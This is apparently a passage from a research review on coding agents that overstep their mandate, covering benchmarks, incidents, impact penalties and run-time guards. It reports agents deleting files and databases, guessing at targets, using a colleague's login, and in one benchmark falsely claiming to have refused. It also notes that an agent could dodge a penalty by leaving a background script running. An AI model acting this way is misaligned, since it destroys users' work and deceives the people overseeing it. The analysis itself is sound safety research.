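To check the scoring program, two people reviewed 50 runs, 25 of which it had flagged as overreach. Qu and colleagues count 19 of those 25 as correct, a precision of 0.76. But one reviewer flagged 15 runs and the other 19, and they disagreed about six, so they must have agreed on only 14, or 56% of the program's positives. They had also already seen the program's verdicts, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. The sample didn't include Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands, which is one side of the most striking comparison.

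Random scoring errors would leave most of the gap between harnesses intact, but the errors may not be random. Qu and colleagues trace the false positives to scenarios in which a file changes between being checked and being used. In these scenarios, a faulty rule flags overreach when the record of the final files is empty. In the repeat run, they counted as overreach 73% of the time in Claude Code and never in OpenHands, so the recording may have worked differently in different harnesses. Leaving them out would reduce Claude Code's rate in that run only from 12.4% to about 10.5%, so this fault can't explain the whole gap.

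Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that timed out. For GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 this hardly matters, because only 12 and 15 runs timed out. Even if all of them had involved overreach, the models' overreach rates in OpenHands would be 6.8% and 3.2%, still well below those in Claude Code.

The figures for Sonnet 4.6 are less reliable. The paper lists 500 runs in Claude Code and reports that 8.8% of them triggered a critical trap. But it reports only 14 critical traps in total, so that rate can cover at most about 160 runs. A similar calculation gives at most about 380 runs in OpenHands. Chance is still unlikely to explain the difference between 27.7% and 1.1%, but the two rates may come from different selections of scenarios. The other two models show smaller differences, but their results are more reliable evidence that the harness matters.

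Ji and colleagues ran two models in two harnesses each and found nearly equal rates of overreach. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on long chains of coding requests. GLM-5.3-Flash, which the paper treats as an exception, broke tests that should have kept passing in 36–62% of chains under three ordinary harnesses and in 26% under a minimal one. Harnesses also had little effect on competence. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether agents solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. A large effect like the one in OverEager-Bench therefore seems to depend on the particular model and harness.

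### Asking as a form of doing nothing

For a coding agent, stopping to ask is almost the same as the inaction baseline, since it leaves every file unchanged. But the agent can also learn from the answer whether the action is within its mandate.

A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose the agent believes that an action is authorised with probability $p$. The action is worth $g$ if authorised and does harm $h$ if not. Asking costs $c$ in delay and annoyance, and the user always answers correctly. Then

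$$\text{value of acting} = pg - (1-p)h \qquad\qquad \text{value of asking} = pg - c$$

so the agent should ask when $(1-p)h$ is greater than $c$. If the agent is 90% sure it may delete `.env.old`, losing the file wrongly would cost 100, and a question costs 1, then acting risks an expected loss of 10 and the agent should ask. With `scratch.tmp`, where a mistake might cost 1, it should just delete the file.

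A statement of scope moves $p$ towards 0 or 1. The harness affects $c$, which is low if a user is waiting to answer and high if a question ends an overnight run. An impact penalty can at best estimate $h$. It has no term for $p$, so it can't distinguish an approved deletion from an unapproved one.

The assumption that users answer correctly is too generous for approval prompts. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts, but its usage data is consistent with them. Users reject very few individual requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. An agent may get better answers by asking a few questions about its plan than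 by asking about every command. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with the prompts switched off.

Automatic checkers can also approve actions the user hasn't permitted because they estimate that the harm would be low. The checker in Codex rates how well the user's request authorises an action and how risky the action is. After Yang and colleagues had stated the scope, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. That would be a reasonable argument for approval if the user might have wanted the action. Once the user has ruled the action out, $p$ is zero, so acting can only do harm, even if the harm is small.

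## Do agents overreach because they do not know what their actions will affect?

An agent can weigh an action's possible harm only if it has some idea of what the action will affect. If agents overreach because they lack this knowledge, they should do less damage once they can see the consequences, even with the same training and permissions.

### Three gaps in knowledge

An agent may not know which object the user means. In an incident that Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have been someone else's.

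An agent may know what it wants to change but not what its command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~`. In a shell, an unescaped `~` stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

An agent may also not know whether anyone can recover what it destroys. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact recovery: the earlier state was recorded in full, the person restoring it needs no one else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. PocketOS's database failed the second condition because only the hosting company could reach the disaster backups. According to *Claude Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database*, PocketOS's own backups were on the same volumes as the data, so the deletion erased both.

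It is hard to label tools by whether their effects can be reversed. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels don't include a way to reverse a call. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Of the 481 they could compare with suppliers' labels, 118 had a different rating from the one the label implied. Their ratings are drafts, though, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts.

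Recovery also depends on what happens after the mistake. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased later work by someone else. An agent can't foresee such later work when it decides whether a deletion is safe.

### What agents noticed in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Some described only a weakness, but 207 described real harm or a working attack. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where the report showed how it reacted. The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the report showed whether recovery was possible.

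Agents evidently often fail to notice damage afterwards, but this doesn't show that they caused it through ignorance. The causes that Zhong and colleagues identified suggest that they often didn't. They attributed 168 of the reports at least partly to the model, and a report could have several causes. In 76 of these, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted archived, and in 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. Only 27 involved using a tool incorrectly, as with the file named `~`.

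In another 28 reports, the harness had shortened a long session and dropped instructions from the model's context. Those agents no longer knew what the user allowed, and knowing more about the consequences of their actions would not have fixed that.

### UnderSpecBench

Ji and colleagues tested what agents do when a request leaves out information. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the request changes. It varies in three ways:

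- **Clarity of intent** has four levels. The clearest requests state the action in full. Vaguer ones remove context and add hints that the system is in production.
- **Certainty of target** also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius** has two levels. The request places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

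This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts. The agents worked in isolated containers with approval prompts switched off. A program compared the environment before and after each run. It counted a run as a safe success if the agent took the right action on the right object and did nothing more. It also recorded whether the agent acted on a wrong target and whether it went beyond the necessary scope, for example by using too broad a command.

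| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

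These are shares of all runs. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% crossed at least one boundary, depending on the configuration.

### When the target is vague

The certainty of the target made the largest difference.

| | Target named exactly | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Safe success, when it acted | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target, when it acted | 9.6% | 75.1% |
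| Exceeded the scope, when it acted | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a safe success rate of about 48% across all runs with an exact target and about 5% across those with the vaguest target. Vague intent lowered safe success less. Among runs in which the agent acted, the rate fell from 50.9% with the clearest intent to 29.4% with the vaguest.

Low success with the vaguest targets is almost inevitable, because a guess among several objects will usually be wrong. The agents' willingness to act in six out of ten of those runs is more revealing. The logs showed no difficulty with the tools. The agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it. Missing knowledge explains why they chose the wrong object but not why they guessed.

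The intended object is also the one the user authorised, so naming it gives the agent permission as well as knowledge. This experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, presumably because "which branch do you mean?" is an easy question to ask. They hardly ever refused outright. How often they asked depended most on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never did.

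Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask. But the model crossed boundaries equally often in both, and it succeeded safely less often in Codex. The extra questions seem to have replaced safe actions and dry runs more than dangerous guesses.

### When a mistake would spread

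A larger blast radius barely changed how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones.

The request itself contained the information about the danger. An unsure agent has more reason to ask when a mistake would do more harm, so agents that gave the damage any weight should have held back more often on shared systems. They mostly didn't, so missing knowledge can't fully explain why they overreach.

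An objective that ignores damage would produce this indifference, as it does in the vase robot. The result is therefore some support for the diagnosis behind impact penalties, but it has several weaknesses:

- A request that names a production system exactly also authorises the agent to act on it, so caution would be out of place in those runs. A comparison restricted to vague targets would be a better test than the overall average.
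- The prompts with vaguer intent also hinted at production, and the action rate fell from 72.3% to 58.5% as intent became vaguer. Some caution about production systems may be hidden in that decline.
- The average conceals small responses. Both configurations with Claude Haiku 4.5 acted about 3 percentage points less often on shared systems, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode acted 5 points less often.

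The agents may also have read the warning without working out what followed from it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this kind of failure in a puzzle where an agent reads records and can then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so if it reads the wrong record, it can no longer change the fact it needs to change. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna played perfectly without this rule, but with it they often read the record they should have avoided.

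A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of these mistakes. Repeating the reminder on every record removed most of them, and notes stating exactly what each record would lock worked no better than the repeated reminder. The models could evidently work out the consequences, but they didn't do so reliably unless prompted when they made each choice. The puzzle is very different from operations work, but a coding agent could fail in the same way if it reads "production" at the start of a session and doesn't think of it again before running a command.

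### Shared infrastructure

How often agents exceeded the scope depended much more on the kind of system they were changing than on the warning in the request. The rate ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% for seven of the benchmark's nine kinds of system, including code repositories and build files. It was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to shared controls. A request to silence one alert may lead the agent to edit a configuration that governs many alerts, even though the user named only one. These results fit the explanation that agents don't know what a command will do, although they might also have known and gone ahead anyway. The 77.2% figure is rough, because the paper's limitations section counts only three task families in that group, while its list of tasks has seven.

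Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, so stronger ones might do better, but greater ability may not be enough. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognize when not to act, reports that this skill improves largely independently of skill at solving tasks. Some agents in that benchmark took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

### Showing agents what they changed

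Zhong and colleagues also tried giving an agent the missing information. They built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files the command created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier state.

The test used 11 small projects. In each, the user asked for a routine task, such as checking the code for errors, and the command for that task also caused hidden damage. Some commands were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose source the agent couldn't see. The prompt didn't tell the agent to look for damage.

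Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of 11 tasks. In the other task, it decompiled the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, it detected and undid the damage in 8 tasks. For example, when a code formatter deleted two documentation files and rewrote two source files, the agent restored the earlier state and then read the script to find out why.

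This is the most direct evidence that missing knowledge causes damage, because the model and the tasks were the same in both conditions. But YoloFS provided a way to undo changes as well as information about them, and the researchers report only one outcome for each task.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal. A setup script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults, and the agent called the result "safe and expected". The third command reset two configuration files, and the agent mistook this for the fixes it had been asked to apply. In each case, the agent knew what had changed but misjudged whether the user would want it. YoloFS kept the changes staged, so the user could still reject them.

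The agent judged the changes by how well they fitted the task rather than by their size. It treated two missing files as a problem after a check for errors, but accepted the loss of a whole source folder during a deployment. An impact penalty calculated from the same list of changes would have penalized the loss of the source folder heavily.

These tasks test side effects better than overreach, because the user had asked for the commands that did the damage. YoloFS also tracks only local files, so it could have shown an agent that a command had just wiped a home directory, but not that a web request had deleted PocketOS's database.

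### Teaching agents what their tools do

YoloFS shows the damage after a command has run, but it would be better if agents knew beforehand. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) builds a simulated office in which every tool is labelled as computing something, reading data, writing data or doing something destructive. "Destructive" covers anything the agent can't take back, including sending an email, because the recipient may already have read it.

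They used the labels to generate and check example solutions, then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate them. The model's instructions included a rule to confirm before any irreversible action, but at this stage it wasn't given the labels.

After training, success on new office tasks of the same kinds rose from 53% to 99%. The untrained model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks, and training almost eliminated them. This reduction did not carry over to an online shop with unfamiliar tools, where the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks and the two main trained versions made 24 and 37.

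Ignorance probably does not explain these calls. Trained versions of the model paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something, and a model that can use a shop presumably knows that placing an order costs money. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to confirm based on which tool it was using rather than what the action would do.

They then added the labels to the tools' descriptions and varied the names of the office tools during training. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. So the model often failed to ask for confirmation even when it had a rule about irreversible actions and a label marking the tool as destructive.

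Training didn't help with ambiguous targets either. When two contacts had the same first name, no version of the model asked which one the user meant. One version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 scheduling tasks.

The models in this study had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may use such labels better. Three other small models also made more unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop after training. But before training they completed few of the shop's tasks, so they probably had fewer opportunities to spend money.

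A more basic limit is that coding agents do much of their work through a shell, and a label on the shell tool can't show what each command will affect. The same deletion command can clear a cache or destroy a project, depending on the folder. Claude Code could not have learned from a label that 614 of the folders it was clearing led to live files.

### Which incidents fit

| Incident | What the agent apparently didn't know | Would knowing have prevented the damage? |
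|---|---|---|
| Codex deleting home directories | Which folder the command would delete | Almost certainly |
| Claude Code deleting 48,000 files | That the folders were links to the live project | Almost certainly |
| Production database mistaken for a test one | Which database it was connected to | Probably |
| PocketOS | That the volume held production data | Partly, since it might still have deleted a staging volume |
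| Replit's code freeze | Unclear | Unclear, but the freeze already ruled out the action |
| Kimi K3 unlocking a file despite a written rule | Nothing obvious | No |

The first three cases fit this explanation best. In the second, InternetUA (2026) reports in *«Я щось зламав»* that the developer had told Claude Code not to change the original working environment. The instruction didn't protect that environment because the agent didn't realize its script would affect it.

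In the first four cases, the agents were wrong about what their commands would affect, and the cause was not a vague phrase such as "the old one". UnderSpecBench tests this kind of mistake mainly through its tasks on shared infrastructure, so its most dramatic result, on vague targets, is less relevant to the famous deletions than it looks. Ji and colleagues present PocketOS as an example of an underspecified request, but nobody there had asked the agent to delete anything.

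Lack of knowledge does little to explain why some agents borrowed a colleague's login or edited code when asked a question. Those agents generally knew what they were using or changing.

### Penalties and mistaken beliefs

An impact penalty based on an agent's own predictions would miss the same damage that the agent misses. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that a deletion will destroy something valuable, which would count as an impact of $d$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the expected penalty is

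$$\lambda\, q\, d$$

If the agent is certain that `$HOME` points to a temporary folder, $q$ is zero, so the penalty is also zero. Raising $\lambda$ would make the agent more cautious about damage it foresees, but would not make the home directory any safer.

A penalty based on the actual effects of an agent's actions could help. If the training environment detects that a script deleted live files through a link, the agent loses reward even though it didn't expect the damage. It could then learn to look for links before deleting folders, if some of its training tasks included links.

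A penalty can also give an agent a reason to find out more. If a check costs $k$ and would reliably reveal the danger, it is worth making when

$$\lambda\, q\, d > k$$

With $q$ at 2%, $d$ at 10, $k$ at 0.05 and $\lambda$ at 1, the left side is 0.2, so the agent should check. With $\lambda$ at zero, checking is never worthwhile. An agent trained on an objective that ignores damage may therefore stay ignorant, since it gets no reward for checking. That could be why the PocketOS agent apparently never opened the hosting company's documentation.

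Missing knowledge and a misspecified objective can thus both contribute to the same accident. Li and Shi provide some evidence for the connection, since their agents learned to read before changing something once they lost reward for skipping that step.

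## Can an impact penalty be applied while a coding agent runs?

A developer could build an impact penalty into the harness instead of training the model with one. The harness could generate several possible commands with the model, subtract a penalty from the value of each, and run the command with the highest score. However, the gridworld formulas don't transfer directly.

### What stands in the way

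A project with 100 files has too many states for relative reachability to compare. The directory with five files had only 32 states, but 100 files have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, even if each file can only be present or absent. A single one-kilobyte file can have $2^{8192}$ different contents.

A designer can describe the computer by a shorter list of features, but someone has to choose them. Naiff and Goel give an extreme example of a bad choice. Suppose an AI measures impact by the mass it displaces, and its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would then add almost nothing to the measured impact. Wu and colleagues' recording of one dependency check took up 165 kilobytes. Their software reduced it to 3.4 kilobytes by keeping only lasting file changes, network attempts, program output and reads of protected files. The list is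 sensible, but it depends on their judgment about what matters.

**Hidden effects.** Wu and colleagues also show why the text of a command isn't enough to predict its effects. The command `make clean && make` deletes temporary build files in one project. In another, whose Makefile defines `clean` differently, it deletes the source code and the Git history. A harness can detect this by running the command in a disposable copy of the project, but that doesn't work for effects on remote servers. Their sandbox blocks outgoing connections because they can't be rolled back, so it can record that a program tried to contact a server but not what the server would have done.

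*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same limit. The system returns an agent and its workspace to an earlier checkpoint, but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Disclosure is even harder to undo because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, people may remember a public message after the agent deletes it.

AUP requires an estimate of how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal after each possible action. Learning to estimate this for a single goal took a million steps in SafeLife. If one of the goals were deploying the user's project, the agent might have to practice deploying it from many different states.

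Naiff and Goel also report that an agent can avoid AUP's penalty on gains by creating a second agent that it doesn't control, because AUP measures only the first agent's own abilities. A coding agent could do something similar by leaving a script running in the background.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) concludes that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, mainly because they require observing the state of the world. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row, since actions are always observable. This proposal is meant to prevent human extinction, and it would do little for coding agents because a single action can cause the harm, as when one web request deleted PocketOS's database. But the objection to impact measures still applies to coding agents, since the state of a company's servers is also hard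 to observe.

Some related quantities may be easier to estimate. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses records of what agents did to estimate their empowerment, roughly how much their choices affect what happens next. But the paper proposes this as a way to evaluate agents, not to restrain them.

### Replacing values with scores

The closest attempt at a run-time penalty is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati. They keep the structure of AUP but replace its learned values with scores from several evaluators. An evaluator can be anything that produces a number, such as a smaller language model or a rule of thumb.

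At each step, the agent proposes some actions, and one of the options is always a cautious default, $a_0$. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from evaluator $i$. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t\, \Delta(s,a)$$

where $U$ is the agent's own rating of the action and $\lambda_t$ is the current weight on the penalty. AUP's designer has to choose a weight and keep it. Here, the system adjusts the weight after each step:

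$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action was a failure and 0 if not (values in between are possible). The parameter $\alpha$ is the failure rate the user is willing to accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments.

Suppose the target $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\eta$ is 0.3 and the weight starts at 0.5. The agent rates an ambitious action at 1 and the default at 0.3, and the evaluators' scores for the two differ by 1 in total.

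1. The ambitious action is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which beats 0.3, so the system runs it. It fails, and the weight rises by 0.3 × 0.9 to 0.77.
2. The same choice comes up again. The ambitious action is now worth only 0.23, so the system runs the default. Nothing goes wrong, and the weight falls by 0.3 × 0.1 to 0.74.

One failure raises the weight as much as nine safe steps lower it, so the weight stays steady only if about one step in ten fails.

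### The guarantee and its conditions

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over steps 0 to $t$ is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough that the system always chooses the default. If every step looked like the example, $\bar\lambda$ would be 0.7, and the failure rate over 100 steps could not exceed 11.7%. The result holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen.

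It requires the default never to fail and every other action to have a penalty above zero. If the evaluators give a harmful action the same scores as the default, no penalty weight will stop the action.

The system also has to learn about each failure. A delay in reporting only slows the adjustment, but a consistent bias keeps the true failure rate off target. If users overlooked half of the failures at random, the true rate could settle at about twice the target. Coding agents are likely to have this problem, since a user may not notice a missing file for weeks.

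The weight rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about losing a production database.

### Results on code and in games

In the coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, with different amounts of effort. The least thorough patch was the default. Ten evaluators, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. The researchers had set the agent up to misbehave, so the test concerns deliberate sabotage rather than ordinary overreach.

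| | Harmful patches accepted, as a share of issues | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system came close to its targets, but with a target of 10%, it solved little more than half as many issues as the agent did with no penalty.

The evaluators also contributed very little. Based on the figures in the table, a harness that ignored the scores and randomly accepted the most thorough patch 17.6% of the time, and the default otherwise, would accept the same 9.7% of harmful patches. It would solve about 15.0% of the issues, compared with the system's 15.3%. At the other targets that Overman and Bayati tried, the system's advantage over such a harness is at most about 1.2 percentage points.

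The adjustable weight can thus meet a target even with poor evaluators, by falling back on the default more often. A repeat with GPT-5.4 fits this explanation, since a single evaluator was enough to keep the rate at 12.2%, against a target of 10%. The adjustment itself worked well when the chance that the most thorough patch was sabotaged jumped from 20% to 80%. The system then accepted a harmful patch for 6.1% of issues, against a target of 5%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

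The other main test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five evaluators scored its options on things like honesty and harm. The default was the option with the fewest violations.

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%. The average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, which is within the variation between runs. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by nearly a quarter, from 435 to 332. Another call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so both the default and the failures depended on a model's judgment.

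Overman and Bayati did use AUP's original values in one experiment, in a gridworld where the danger varied with the seasons. The adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, while a fixed weight with about the same failure rate earned 62. The method was used outside the gridworld only after its designers had replaced the formal measure of impact, which supports Osogami's view.

### Learning what can be undone

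Another approach has the agent learn from experience which actions it can reverse. One earlier method trains a neural network to guess which of two states came first. If one state nearly always precedes the other, the step between them is probably irreversible.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, use a simpler estimate, $\Phi(s,a)$, which tracks how often the agent gets back to state $s$ within a fixed number of moves after taking action $a$. The reward becomes

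$$r' = r - \lambda\,\big(1 - \Phi(s,a)\big)$$

They also give the agent an undo. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the agent returns to its previous state.

The tests used two small standard worlds, one with a cliff and one with a taxi, and did not involve language models. The table shows results for the cliff world.

| Agent | Falls per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2.21 | −399.8 |
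| With the reversibility penalty only | 2.38 | −427.5 |
| With the undo only | 0.004 | −174.9 |
| With both | 0.004 | −179.8 |

The penalty alone made the agent slightly worse, and all of the improvement came from the undo. The same was true in the taxi world. These results are poor evidence for penalizing irreversible actions, and a coding agent has no undo when it permanently deletes something.

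The estimate would also be hard to use on a real computer. It depends on the agent returning to exactly the same state, which rarely happens on a machine that constantly writes logs. The agent also has to take an action several times to learn that it can't be reversed. A cautious starting guess would help, but Sorstkins and colleagues found that caution worked best in the cliff environment and optimism worked best in the taxi environment, so the designer would need to know in advance how dangerous the environment is.

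### Blocking what can't be undone

A run-time guard can instead use rules that people have written about which actions are reversible. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested such a guard on six language models doing customer-service tasks, not coding. Before each change to a booking or an order, the guard looks for a sequence of steps $\pi$ that would undo it and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

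$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

An exact reversal scores close to 1, a reversal that leaves a cancellation fee scores lower, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. The guard blocks anything that scores below 0.8.

The guard improved average task reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The gains were mostly on airline tasks with weaker models. On retail tasks, it cut gpt-oss-120B's reward from 0.455 to 0.213 and blocked the model 150 times from returning delivered items. The customer may want the return, but the guard, like an impact penalty, does not account for permission.

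Kang and colleagues also ran a version of the guard with so few rules that it blocked nearly every change on the airline tasks. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full guard in the same tests. The gains may therefore come from stopping weak models from making changes, whether or not those changes were reversible.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility ratings to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again mostly outside coding. In 1,209 harmless runs, their guard would have paused for approval 1,904 times. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have paused 1,895 times, so rating reversibility did not reduce interruptions.

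*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a guard for shell commands. The guard runs harmless commands immediately, blocks known destructive ones, and takes a snapshot before any uncertain command. It restores the snapshot only if the command reports an error. If a script deleted the wrong 48,000 files without an error, the guard would count it as a success and discard the snapshot.

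Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, handles this case better. It runs each command in a copy of the project, and a language model compares the observed effects with the user's request, then decides whether to keep them. In tests with a language-model coding agent on 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% under six existing systems. Only 174 tasks involved an agent's own mistake on a reasonable request. The rest used planted instructions or dangerous requests.

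In a second test, the danger was hidden in tools the user had asked the agent to run. Caper reduced harm to 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for the existing systems, and blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. When Wu and colleagues gave the approver predicted rather than observed effects, harm fell but false alarms did not.

### How much of the theory is left

| | Compares the action with | Measures impact by | Uses the result to |
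|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Doing nothing | Changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals | Subtract a penalty with a fixed weight |
| Overman and Bayati | A cautious default | Changes in evaluators' scores | Subtract a penalty with an adjustable weight |
| Kang and colleagues | The state before the action | Written rules about what can be undone | Block the action or allow it |
| Wu and colleagues | The project before the command | A model's judgment of the observed effects | Block the action or allow it |

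Overman and Bayati's system builds on AUP, keeping its baseline and weighted penalty. But it relies on evaluators to notice when something is wrong, rather than on AUP's assumption about how goals relate to one another.

Penalizing gains also makes less sense in the formula's new role. AUP penalizes both gains and losses to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, but when applied to evaluators' scores, the same rule penalizes good work. If an evaluator scores the default at 6 out of 10, a patch that scores 9 receives the same penalty as one that scores 3.

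Judgment has an advantage over a formal measure because an evaluator can read the user's request. In a simpler version of their coding test, Overman and Bayati had one evaluator look for changes to unrelated files and another check whether each change was necessary. Such evaluators could distinguish between the two users with identical directories. But a baseline adds little once an evaluator can judge permission. Caper's approver, for example, judges effects against the request without calculating a penalty.
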